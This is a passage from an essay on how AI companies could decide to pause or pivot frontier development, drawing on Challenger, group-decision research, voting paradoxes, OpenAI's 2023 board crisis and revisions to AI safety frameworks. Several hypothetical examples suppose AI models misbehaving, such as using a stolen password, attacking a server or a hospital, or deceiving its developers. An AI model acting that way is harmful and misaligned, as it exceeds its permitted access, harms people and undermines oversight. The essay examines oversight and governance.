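If Vaughan is right, a better poll might not have saved Challenger. Fifteen working engineers took part in the call, and the Commission took testimony only from the seven who opposed the launch. If the other eight favoured it, a simple majority would have approved the launch by eight votes to seven, while a rule requiring a two-thirds vote to launch would have stopped it.

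Boisjoly complained about Vaughan's account, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because seven engineers from the same culture did object. The booster engineers had also won a two-month delay to an earlier launch, so it was possible to stop a launch within that culture.

Normalization needs a different remedy from the faults in the meeting. Suppose an AI company lets each new model be up to 10% riskier than the last one it accepted. No single step looks alarming, but the accepted risk can more than double in eight steps. The company should therefore compare each model with a limit it set at the start, and have someone who did not approve the earlier exceptions review them all together. NASA's top officials did not know about the six waivers. Even a disaster may not reset the standard for long. In a later preface to *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (2015) describes a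 similar decision process behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

### When each person holds a different piece of the evidence

At Thiokol, the engineers at least got to present their evidence. A group can also fail because nobody mentions the decisive facts. In Stasser and Titus's *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), students met in groups of four to choose among three fictional candidates for student president. Each candidate had 16 attributes. The best candidate had eight good, four bad and four neutral attributes, while the other two each had four good, four bad and eight neutral.

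In some groups every member read everything. In the others, each member read all four of the best candidate's bad attributes but only two of the eight good ones. Different members read different pairs, so the group together still had all the information. The researchers also split the rivals' faults among members in the same way. In half of these conditions most members first favoured the same rival, and in the other half they were divided between the two rivals.

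| What members read | Preferred the best candidate before discussion | Preferred the best candidate afterwards | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Different parts, favouring one rival | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Different parts, favouring two rivals | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Overall, 18% of the groups with divided information chose the best candidate. Discussion slightly strengthened the students' first impressions when it should have corrected them. The researchers had even warned the students that others in the group might know things they did not.

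Widely known facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. All seven groups that chose the best candidate despite the divided information happened to include at least two members who had favoured that candidate from the start.

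*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of this kind. Groups whose information was divided among members were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which every member had all of it. Groups decided better when they brought up more of the facts that only one member had. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) describes an experiment in which groups chose the winner of a teaching award. They talked more about what everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

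OpenAI had a similar problem in early July 2026, when the leaders handling its incident did not know about the message board that two groups of staff had already found. A longer meeting of those leaders would not have helped unless someone from either group had attended.

### Following the first speaker

The order in which people speak can also hide evidence. Suppose the nine panel members described earlier, who each recognise a dangerous run 70% of the time and a safe one 80% of the time, now speak one after another. If 10% of runs are dangerous and a missed stop is five times as bad as a false one, a member should want to stop when the chance of danger is above 17%.

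The first member thinks the run is safe and says "continue", which lowers the estimated chance of danger to 4%. The second privately thinks the run is dangerous, but this impression raises the estimate only to 13%, so the second also says "continue". The third knows that the second would have said "continue" whatever their private impression, so the third is in the same position and also says "continue". The same applies to each later member, so all nine support the run even if eight of them privately thought it was dangerous.

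Economists call this an information cascade. If the members all reason this way, 37% of dangerous runs continue and 5% of safe ones stop. If they vote simultaneously and five votes are enough to stop a run, those figures fall to 10% and 2%. Speaking in turn makes both errors more common because the group never learns the later speakers' own impressions.

Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the idea in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. Each participant privately saw a ball drawn from one of two urns, then publicly guessed which urn it came from. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible, and in some of them participants settled on the wrong urn.

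A real panel can avoid this more easily, because its members can share their evidence as well as their conclusions. A second speaker who says "continue, although I saw something odd in the logs" reveals evidence that later speakers in the model would not see. But people often defer to confident colleagues. Lund testified that Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed.

### Moving further in the same direction

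Discussion often makes a group's initial view more extreme, which psychologists call group polarisation. Stasser and Titus describe one explanation, Burnstein and Vinokur's persuasive arguments theory. If most members lean one way, most of the new arguments they hear from each other will support that side. The effect can also help a group that starts out right. Among the students in their study who had read all the information, support for the best candidate rose from 67% to 85% after discussion.

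In *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman studied more than 500 mock juries. Juries tended to be more severe than their typical member when jurors had individually favoured severe punishment, and more lenient when jurors had favoured leniency.

Polarisation could therefore lead a panel of worried safety researchers to halt unnecessarily, as well as lead a panel of product managers to continue when it should halt. This is another reason to mix the membership and to record members' views before they meet.

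### Would experts do better?

The students had little at stake in their choice. The task's only right answer was the one that the information as a whole supported. An AI company's panel could take days, look up the logs and ask whoever ran the test.

Its members would also know one another, which seems to help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the culprit in a crime. They found that groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups containing people who knew each other did better when each member had different clues. The groups with acquaintances pooled their information, while strangers tended just to add up their opinions.

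Professional training does not remove the bias towards shared information. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996), in *Diagnosing Groups*, showed hospital doctors and medical students different videos of the same patient and asked them to agree on a diagnosis. The teams discussed shared facts more, and sooner, than facts that only one member had seen.

Real stakes give people a reason to be careful, but they also bring pressure from customers, deadlines and bosses, which most of these experiments leave out. The experts at Thiokol faced all of these pressures and knew that lives were at risk. The effect at an AI company would probably run in the same direction as in the laboratory, but there is no good reason to expect the same eightfold difference.

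### Writing facts down, then voting in secret

*Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a summary of research, reports that groups share more when members try to recall the relevant facts before they meet. Writing the facts down is not enough. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, students privately recorded a preference and listed everything they could remember before the discussion, but most groups whose information was divided among members still chose badly. The researchers had collected the lists, so nobody else in the group read them. A company should circulate each member's notes to the whole panel before the discussion starts.

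A secret first ballot should reduce both cascades and pressure from superiors. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer aloud. They went along with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers privately. Lund was in a harder position than Asch's volunteers because the people he would have contradicted included his boss and his company's main customer.

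Voting too early can do harm. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 31 groups began with a majority favouring one candidate, and that candidate won in 30 of them. Announcing an early majority would probably make such a lead even harder to overturn. The panel should therefore read the circulated notes, vote secretly, discuss, and then vote secretly again.

### Silent leaders and appointed critics

The evidence for having leaders speak last is mostly indirect. In the cascade example, if a chief executive spoke first and always said "continue", the whole panel would follow every time, provided the others took the statement as an honest judgement. Having the chief executive speak last prevents this, but whoever speaks first can still start a cascade, so a simultaneous vote protects better. A leader's silence also does little if everyone already knows about the release date. Mason did not need to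 argue for the launch at length, because NASA had already made its displeasure clear.

An appointed critic, or devil's advocate, argues against whatever the group seems to prefer. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The benefit may shrink when the evidence is more heavily divided. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues tested a related method in which members act as advocates during the discussion. These groups brought up more information than groups without advocates.

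A critic can only use facts that someone has brought to the meeting. Groups whose members were divided between two inferior candidates did no better than the rest, though Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help. Thiokol had critics, too. Mason agreed that Boisjoly and Thompson knew the seals well, and the managers heard them out and overruled them. An AI company would gain most from appointing a critic when nobody has objected, and could choose someone from outside the project who has had time to read the logs.

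### Anonymous estimates in rounds

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces much of the discussion. Members send estimates and reasons to an organiser, who circulates them without names. Members then revise their estimates, usually over two or more rounds.

In their review *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) found that Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and about the same in two. Delphi groups also beat a simple average of separate estimates in 12 of 16 studies. But the review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods, and forecasting exercises differ from decisions about halting work.

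The organiser has to circulate reasons as well as numbers. Suppose five members put the chance that a model is dangerous at 2%, 3%, 3%, 5% and 40%. If the members see only the median, 3%, the person who said 40% may conclude they overreacted. If the members also read that this person found that the model had used a stolen password, the other four may raise their estimates instead.

Two rounds would fit within a 72-hour deliberation period, provided the work is already stopped. The method is too slow for deciding whether to halt an agent that is attacking a server.

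### Go, no-go and maybe

A warning can also fail because it is too vague. On the morning of the Challenger launch, ice covered much of the pad, though it did not turn out to cause the accident. Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, thought flying debris made the launch unsafe. Its representative recalled telling NASA, "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly." NASA's managers did not take this as a request to stop. The Commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous, but also criticised NASA for again seeming to demand proof of danger.

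In the Los Angeles Times article *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, a speaker at the end of the hearings complained of "a lot of 'maybes'" and said that people should have to take stands and that a record should be kept. An AI company could ask each member for a signed "continue" or "stop" and treat any other answer as "stop". This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, and a hesitant member doesn't have to demand a stop.

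The record also has to reach whoever makes the final decision. Reinartz told the director of his own NASA centre about Thiokol's concern but chose not to tell the officials who decided on the launch. Late that night, Mulloy telephoned the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, about the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. He considered the matter resolved at his own level. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation. An AI company could send every member's answer and reasons directly to the board, without a manager summarising them first.

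## Deciding on a pivot

A company with a good procedure for pauses still needs a separate one for pivots. Everyone on the call the night before the Challenger launch at least knew what they had to decide and by when. An AI company has no such deadline for deciding whether it should still be building more capable models, and a "no" could mean several different things.

### Why the pause procedure does not fit

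A pivot is much harder to reverse than a pause, so no engineer should be able to order a pivot alone. A board can take a month to decide, as long as provisional halts still cover emergencies.

The people who can order a pause may not be able to order a pivot. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026). The committee is not known to have the power to decide what OpenAI's researchers should work on instead.

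It is also hard to choose a default for the period while the board debates. Stopping all research for six months would be close to a pivot. But carrying on as usual favours the existing plan, because every month the company hires more people for it and signs more contracts. The board could instead freeze only the steps that are hard to reverse, such as signing a five-year contract for computing power.

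Evidence for a pivot usually arrives in small pieces. Suppose a company's plan depends on solving certain safety problems, and the board sets a research milestone every three months. The company has a 40% chance of missing each milestone if the plan is sound and an 80% chance if it is hopeless, so each miss doubles the odds that the plan is hopeless. If the board starts at a 10% chance that it is hopeless, four misses in a row raise that to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64%. No single miss looks like a crisis, and a board that explains each one away will still put the chance at 10% after a year.

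A board that votes only "to pivot" has not chosen a plan, because the word can also cover plans that conflict with one another. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes two broad plans for avoiding an AI catastrophe. Plan A is to work for a global pause, ideally lasting decades. Under Plan C, which applies if that fails, the careful companies try to stay as far ahead as they can, pause together for as long as their lead allows, and spend that time on alignment research with help from very advanced AI. A company following Plan C has to keep training models for now, and would waste its lead if it stopped too early. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China, then resume as slowly as possible only if the talks failed.

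### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the most specific published promise to change course. The company commits to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but suggests a typical condition, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The aim was to prevent a race late in AGI development that left no time for safety precautions. OpenAI's later post *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

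Someone would have to judge whether the rival was safety-conscious, how close it was, and whether it was ahead. The Charter does not say who, so presumably OpenAI's own leaders would decide whether the condition had been met, and they would have the most to lose by deciding that it had. The two years are how far ahead the forecast looks, and the Charter does not require anyone to make that forecast by a particular date.

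The suggested condition is also ambiguous. If "success" means building AGI first, each company in an even four-way race has at most a 25% chance, so the clause never applies to the close race it was meant to prevent. If it means building AGI at all, several rivals could qualify at once, and the Charter has no rule for which of them OpenAI should help.

Some people think OpenAI has already met the condition. daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* summarises their argument that Sam Altman's forecasts put AGI about two years away while OpenAI's models trailed Anthropic's and Google's in public rankings. But a ranking of current models is weak evidence about who will build AGI. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* reports that Altman told TIME he expects OpenAI to have, by the end of 2026, an internal system it would call AGI. The clause does not apply if Altman believes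 OpenAI will get there first, and a chief executive can nearly always believe that in a close race.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, leaves out the promise to assist a rival. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That slightly overstates the change, since the document does not repeal the Charter. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding, which sounds more like a joint pause than dropping out of the race. He also promises openness about when, how and why the company's principles change, but the document does not explain why the promise to assist a rival is missing.

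By November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* was arguing that, from a commercial perspective, competition drives progress and helps prevent concentration of power. The clause may still be formally in force, but it is hard to imagine OpenAI's leaders applying it.

Another promise that depended on AGI seems to have ended the day after Altman's principles appeared. Willison (2026) traced the history of this clause, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Microsoft had money at stake, so it had a strong reason to dispute whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. No outside party has a comparable reason to enforce the promise to assist a rival.

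### What Anthropic said it would do if alignment proved very hard

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described three kinds of scenario. In optimistic ones, existing techniques are largely enough to align advanced AI. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible, but researchers can prevent it with a lot of work. In pessimistic ones, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so nobody should build it. Anthropic's role would then be to gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, the response could instead be to put collective effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime.

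This is weaker than it first appears because the passage does not plainly promise that Anthropic would halt its own work while others continued, set a date, or say who would judge. It does describe the failure of safety techniques as a key sign to look for, but it also warns that the worst scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. In that case, a company could meet every safety milestone and learn little from it.

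In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should always act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not. It does not appear to have withdrawn that statement, but the promise to stop that Amodei, its chief executive, made in November 2026 applies only if Anthropic comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely. The new wording lets the company continue while it is unsure, whereas the old wording called for caution.

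Many people at Anthropic are unsure. In September, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that three Anthropic researchers had gone public with their fears. One, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that "Jacob is correct here". Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*. These statements don't necessarily meet the condition for a pivot, because a serious chance of catastrophe also fits the intermediate scenarios, in which Anthropic planned to keep building.

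It is also unclear whether any number would be high enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic by supposing that things go well with a probability of about 80% if Anthropic builds advanced AI first, and about 60% if someone else does. Stopping alone then makes matters worse unless it leads others to stop. If a general halt would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, and *q* is the chance that Anthropic's stopping brings one about, stopping is better when

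0.95*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*) > 0.80

which means *q* has to be above 57%. Anyone who thinks the rivals are as careful as Anthropic should stop at a much lower *q*. So two people can agree on how dangerous the technology is and still disagree about the pivot, and no test of a model will settle it for them.

Leaving the decision to Amodei creates a further problem. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei has to believe careful work can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. The belief may still be right, but his need to hold it is a good reason to have somebody else, perhaps the Long-Term Benefit Trust, judge whether the evidence still supports it.

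### Two pivots that have happened

Anthropic has made a small pivot without deciding that its condition was met. Nolan reports that in recent months the company moved dozens of technical staff to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They came mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). In late November, Anthropic was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, describes this second move as a plan, so it is unclear how many had changed jobs by then.

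If the two groups total 150 people, they are under 3% of the staff that LinkedIn listed in July. Their share of the people who build models must be larger, but Anthropic has not published it. It is also unclear how much their work will change. The 2023 statement includes a category called "alignment capabilities", methods that make models safer and often more useful to customers, so an engineer who moves into that work may still be improving the product.

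Amodei announced the transfer together with the six-week delay to the next model. The essay says of the delay, "We recently decided," without naming a board, committee or vote. The transfer may not have needed a vote, since chief executives routinely reassign staff. That makes a gradual pivot easy to start, but a chief executive could also move the staff back without telling anyone. Anthropic could make a secret reversal harder by publishing every quarter how many researchers and how much computing power it devotes to safety.

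The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, changed course more completely. It had spent years on the theory of how to align a very capable AI. In December 2020 its leaders announced that the main research effort they had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI said it would put policy work and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It would argue for an international halt to the development of AI smarter than people.

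MIRI's leaders seem to have made this decision themselves, and nothing public suggests that the staff voted on it. They announced a new plan about three years after admitting that the old one had failed. MIRI was small and funded by donations, and it had no customers to lose or frontier model to abandon. An AI company would not have these advantages, so it should work out its alternatives well before it expects to need them.

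### Three options and the order of the votes

Majority voting can produce a strange result when a board is choosing among alternatives. Suppose nine members must choose whether to continue, pause or pivot, and they split into three groups of three.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Continue | Pause | Pivot | The work is safe, and a pause would at least be short |
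| B | Pause | Pivot | Continue | The board needs time, but carrying on is the worst option |
| C | Pivot | Continue | Pause | The plan is wrong, and a pause would waste the lead without fixing it |

Continuing beats pausing by six votes to three, with the support of groups A and C. Pausing beats pivoting by the same margin, with the support of A and B, and pivoting also beats continuing by six to three, with the support of B and C. Whatever the board chooses, two thirds of its members would prefer one particular alternative. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, in the same work in which he proved the jury theorem.

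Boards usually vote on two options at a time, so the person who sets the agenda can decide the outcome. The option left out of the first vote wins if everyone votes honestly. Members who think ahead may vote differently, but the result still depends on the order of the votes.

| First vote | The winner then faces | Result with honest voting | Result if members think ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue or pause | Pivot | Pivot | Pause |
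| Pause or pivot | Continue | Continue | Pivot |
| Pivot or continue | Pause | Pause | Continue |

A chief executive who wants to continue and expects members to vote honestly can ask the board to choose first between pausing and pivoting, which sounds like a reasonable way to find the best alternative. Pausing wins that vote and then loses to continuing. But if members foresee this, group B will vote for the pivot in the first round, because its favourite, pausing, would lose in the second.

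The paradox needs an unusual mix of opinions. If each member of a very large electorate ranked three options at random, a cycle like this would appear about 9% of the time. The cycle disappears if everyone sees pausing as the compromise between the other two options. Group C ranks pausing last, but if it ranked pausing second, pausing would beat both alternatives. Group C's ranking is still plausible, because someone who accepts Alexander's Plan C could well think that stopping alone today is worse than carrying on.

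### Ways round the paradox

With approval voting, each member votes for every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most votes wins. There is only one round, so nobody can manipulate the order. In this example, though, the result depends on how many options each group approves. If all three groups approve their top two, every option gets six votes. If only one group approves its second choice, that option wins with six votes to three for each of the others. The winner would be pausing if that group is A, pivoting if it is B, and continuing if it is C. Members therefore have a reason to hide their second choice, because supporting it might defeat their first.

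A board could also vote on whether to change course before voting on how, so that members who agree the present plan is wrong do not split their votes. But group C's vote on the first question depends on how its members expect the second vote to go. If they vote for change in the hope of a pivot, A and B will then choose a pause, which is C's last choice. If C's members foresee this, they will vote against change, and the company will keep its present plan even though six of the nine board members would rather pivot.

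Voting on how to change course before voting on whether to do it lets people know what they are deciding in the second vote. New Zealand used this order for its flag. Voters chose the best alternative design in 2015, then voted in 2016 to keep the old flag. On the divided board, however, this order suits a chief executive who wants to continue.

The best remedy is probably to have members rank all the options on one secret ballot and then compare every pair. If one option beats each of the others, the company should adopt it. If there is a cycle, no option is the majority's choice, and everyone can see this from the count. The board then follows a rule it wrote beforehand, such as starting no larger training run for 30 days and then voting again with more evidence. The written rule prevents the chair from claiming a majority choice when there is none.

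Ranking helps only if the ballot lists the right options. A chair who leaves off "move half the researchers to safety work" has more influence than one who only chooses the order of the options. Any two members should therefore be able to add an option if they say how it would affect staff and computing power.

### A date or a trigger

Nobody will rank the alternatives to the company's present plan unless the question is on the agenda. A pause usually starts with a trigger, but for a pivot the company could instead set a date on which the board must decide whether the plan still makes sense.

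Setting a date to decide on a pivot helps most when the evidence builds up slowly. A fourth missed milestone looks much like the third, so the board has no clear moment to act. The trigger in OpenAI's Charter depends on somebody recognising that it has been met, and the company's leaders can avoid the question by never raising it. A set date puts the question on the agenda, so leaders can't avoid it that way and nobody has to take the awkward step of proposing that the company give up its main business.

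However, the review date may come too late. If the evidence becomes strong enough to justify a pivot at a random moment, a yearly review adds an average delay of six months. A company that finishes a model every 60 days would build about three more during that delay. Quarterly reviews cut the average delay to six weeks, but a board that asks four times a year whether the company should exist in its present form may soon treat the question as a formality. Managers can also time good news for the review and tell anyone who raises a concern in March to wait until June.

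A trigger allows a faster response than a scheduled review and concentrates attention. If a company's best method for detecting deception in its models suddenly fails, it would be foolish to wait for the annual review. In a 2023 statement, Anthropic warned that signs of a pessimistic scenario might be "sudden and hard to spot". A company therefore needs triggers to respond to sudden signs, as well as regular searches for signs it could otherwise miss.

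A company can have both a scheduled review and triggers, as long as a trigger can bring the review forward but never postpone it. The review also needs a default. For example, the authority to start a larger training run could expire on the review date unless the board votes to renew it. If the board never took up the question, the company's largest new projects would pause while its existing products kept earning money. The default is a pause rather than a pivot because a pivot needs a plan.

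Before each review closes, every member could write down what they expect to see by the next one and what result would make them change the plan. A member who wrote in January that two more missed milestones would be enough to change it will find it harder to explain them away in July.

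## Capture, override and changes to the rules

A board can choose good triggers, a sensible voting rule and regular review dates, and still fail to stop the company. The people who check the company may come to depend on it, or a superior may override them. The company may rewrite a rule once the rule starts to constrain what it can do. Or the board may make a decision that it can't sustain, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023.

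### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 the six-member board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Its members were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders, the smallest possible majority, voted to remove Altman as chief executive and director, and Brockman as chair. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it, but gave no examples.

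Brockman and three senior researchers resigned within hours. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computers, had no seat on the board and learned of Altman's removal only shortly before the public did. Over the weekend, executives and investors pressed the directors to bring Altman back. The directors refused and on Sunday night appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.

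On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to join that team unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the board's actions. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

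### The power to decide and the power to be obeyed

The directors had the formal authority to remove Altman. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that they had acted within their broad discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required his removal. In practice, though, the power lay with employees who could leave and a company ready to hire them.

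If the directors had held firm, they might have kept legal control of a company with hardly any staff, while the same people did similar work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say. An order to halt a training run could fail in the same way. To withstand determined opposition, the order has to apply wherever the people and computers go.

The crisis does not show that staff would revolt against a safety pause, because the board gave no specific safety reason for removing Altman. Shear wrote that the directors had not removed him over any particular disagreement about safety, and WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development were not the cause. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety played some part in the loss of trust. But nobody had asked the staff to stop dangerous work.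 They were losing a popular chief executive for reasons the board would not explain, and a planned sale of their shares was in doubt. They might have behaved very differently if they had read logs of a model attacking a hospital.

It is also unclear how many would have left, since signing became easier once most colleagues had signed. The threat to leave can also favour a pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in August 2026 that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused, as Axios reported. That is one person's judgement, but several of the company's senior safety staff had already left. Before it votes, a board that expects resistance should therefore decide how much of its evidence it can show staff, and have someone ready to run the company.

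### How Anthropic's promise to pause disappeared

OpenAI's directors lost a confrontation. Anthropic's promise to pause disappeared without one, when the company changed its own policy.

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, set a level of protection for each level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central sentence: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures.

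Before Anthropic gave up its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, it loosened some of the details. The promise still stood in October 2024, but a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would now trigger more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter protections. Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance for the board to approve, and allowed improvements to accumulate for six months instead of three between full assessments. It had a reason for each change. For example, its best tests kept changing, so a board-approved list would soon be out of date.

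Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ widely for models that could automate AI research. For these models, the policy recommends that any developer make a strong argument that even malicious insiders could not cause a catastrophe, which would probably require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish what it finds, but it does not guarantee that these measures will be enough.

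Anthropic has replaced its general promise to pause with published risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with public updates on whether it has met them. The policy describes these safety goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Outsiders must review a risk report only if it covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic's remaining duties to delay depend on what rivals are doing.

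### The argument over the change

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others trained powerful models with weak protections, they would set the pace, and the paused company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also found that it could not say in detail, years ahead, which tests and protections would be right. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

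The image comes from the story of Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. It suits the critics' argument better than Anthropic's. A promise to pause is useful because the company will one day be tempted to break it, most likely by competition.

Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes another objection, from Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the new policy. Painter worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Under the old policy, a model either crossed a threshold or did not. The new policy's risk reports weigh risks against benefits, so each new model can look only slightly worse than the last, much as damage to the shuttle's O-rings did.

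The policy contains some evidence for the critics. Anthropic says earlier versions were a "forcing function" that made teams finish safety work they might otherwise have put off. The company also promises to try not to weaken the roadmap's goals simply because it cannot achieve them. Anthropic could reply that it dropped the pause because of its rivals, not because the safety work was too hard. But a company that had fallen behind on safety work could usually give the same explanation, since it would usually have rivals too.

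Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. That is the best defence of its timing, because the company changed its promise in public before a crisis instead of breaking it during one. But nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept the promise. Its voluntary pauses later in 2026 show that a company can stop without a rule, but its leaders decided when to begin them and can decide when to end them.

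### OpenAI's rewrite during a pause

On August 18, 2026, with its largest training run on hold after the warning about Astra, OpenAI said it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the reason was that models were "approaching or reaching" thresholds that the company had mostly imagined in 2023. OpenAI said the new approach "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework, and The Next Web reported that outside organisations would help to revise it.

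OpenAI does not seem to have loosened its rules to end the pause. It restarted the run on August 28 and, four days later, rated Astra Critical under the old framework. It used the same framework to conclude that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and released the model on September 3.

OpenAI's leaders did not need to rewrite the framework to release Astra, because the framework lets them judge what is sufficient. A company will feel more pressure to change a precise rule, such as "no release within 90 days of a Critical finding", than a vague one, because it can argue that it has met the vague one.

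The existing framework also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make the exception better than an unlimited one, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

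The rewrite has so far produced guidance and descriptions of practice, but no replacement for the old framework. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that the company was working on a framework for this. In November, OpenAI published an account of its safeguards in research, internal use and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group "may" check these decisions, and the board's committee oversees them. For training, this looks stricter than the old framework, but the company's leaders still control both the standard and the decision.

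### Making rules slower to change

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. It announced version 3.0 the day the new rules took effect. California's frontier AI law does not require advance notice either, and gives a large developer 30 days after a material change to its published framework to publish the new text and a justification.

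A company could instead delay any change that loosens its rules, for example by 90 days, while letting stricter rules start at once. Any decision already under way would stay under the old rules. Anthropic's promise to pause would have lasted until May 25, 2026, giving critics, staff and the Trust three months to object, although nothing suggests the board would have changed its mind. OpenAI would have had to decide what happened to Astra under its old framework.

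Companies could get round the 90-day delay by calling a looser rule an improvement. Version 3.0 added risk reports but removed the promise to pause, so its supporters could describe it as stricter overall. The simplest test is whether a change removes a firm commitment. If it does, it should wait, whatever else the company has added. The delay must also apply to changes to the delay itself, or a board could abolish it and then drop the pause without waiting.

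A delay mainly protects against haste. It won't protect a rule that the chief executive, the board and most of the staff have decided to abandon, but it would give dissenters time to object before the rule is gone.

### Checkers who need the company's goodwill

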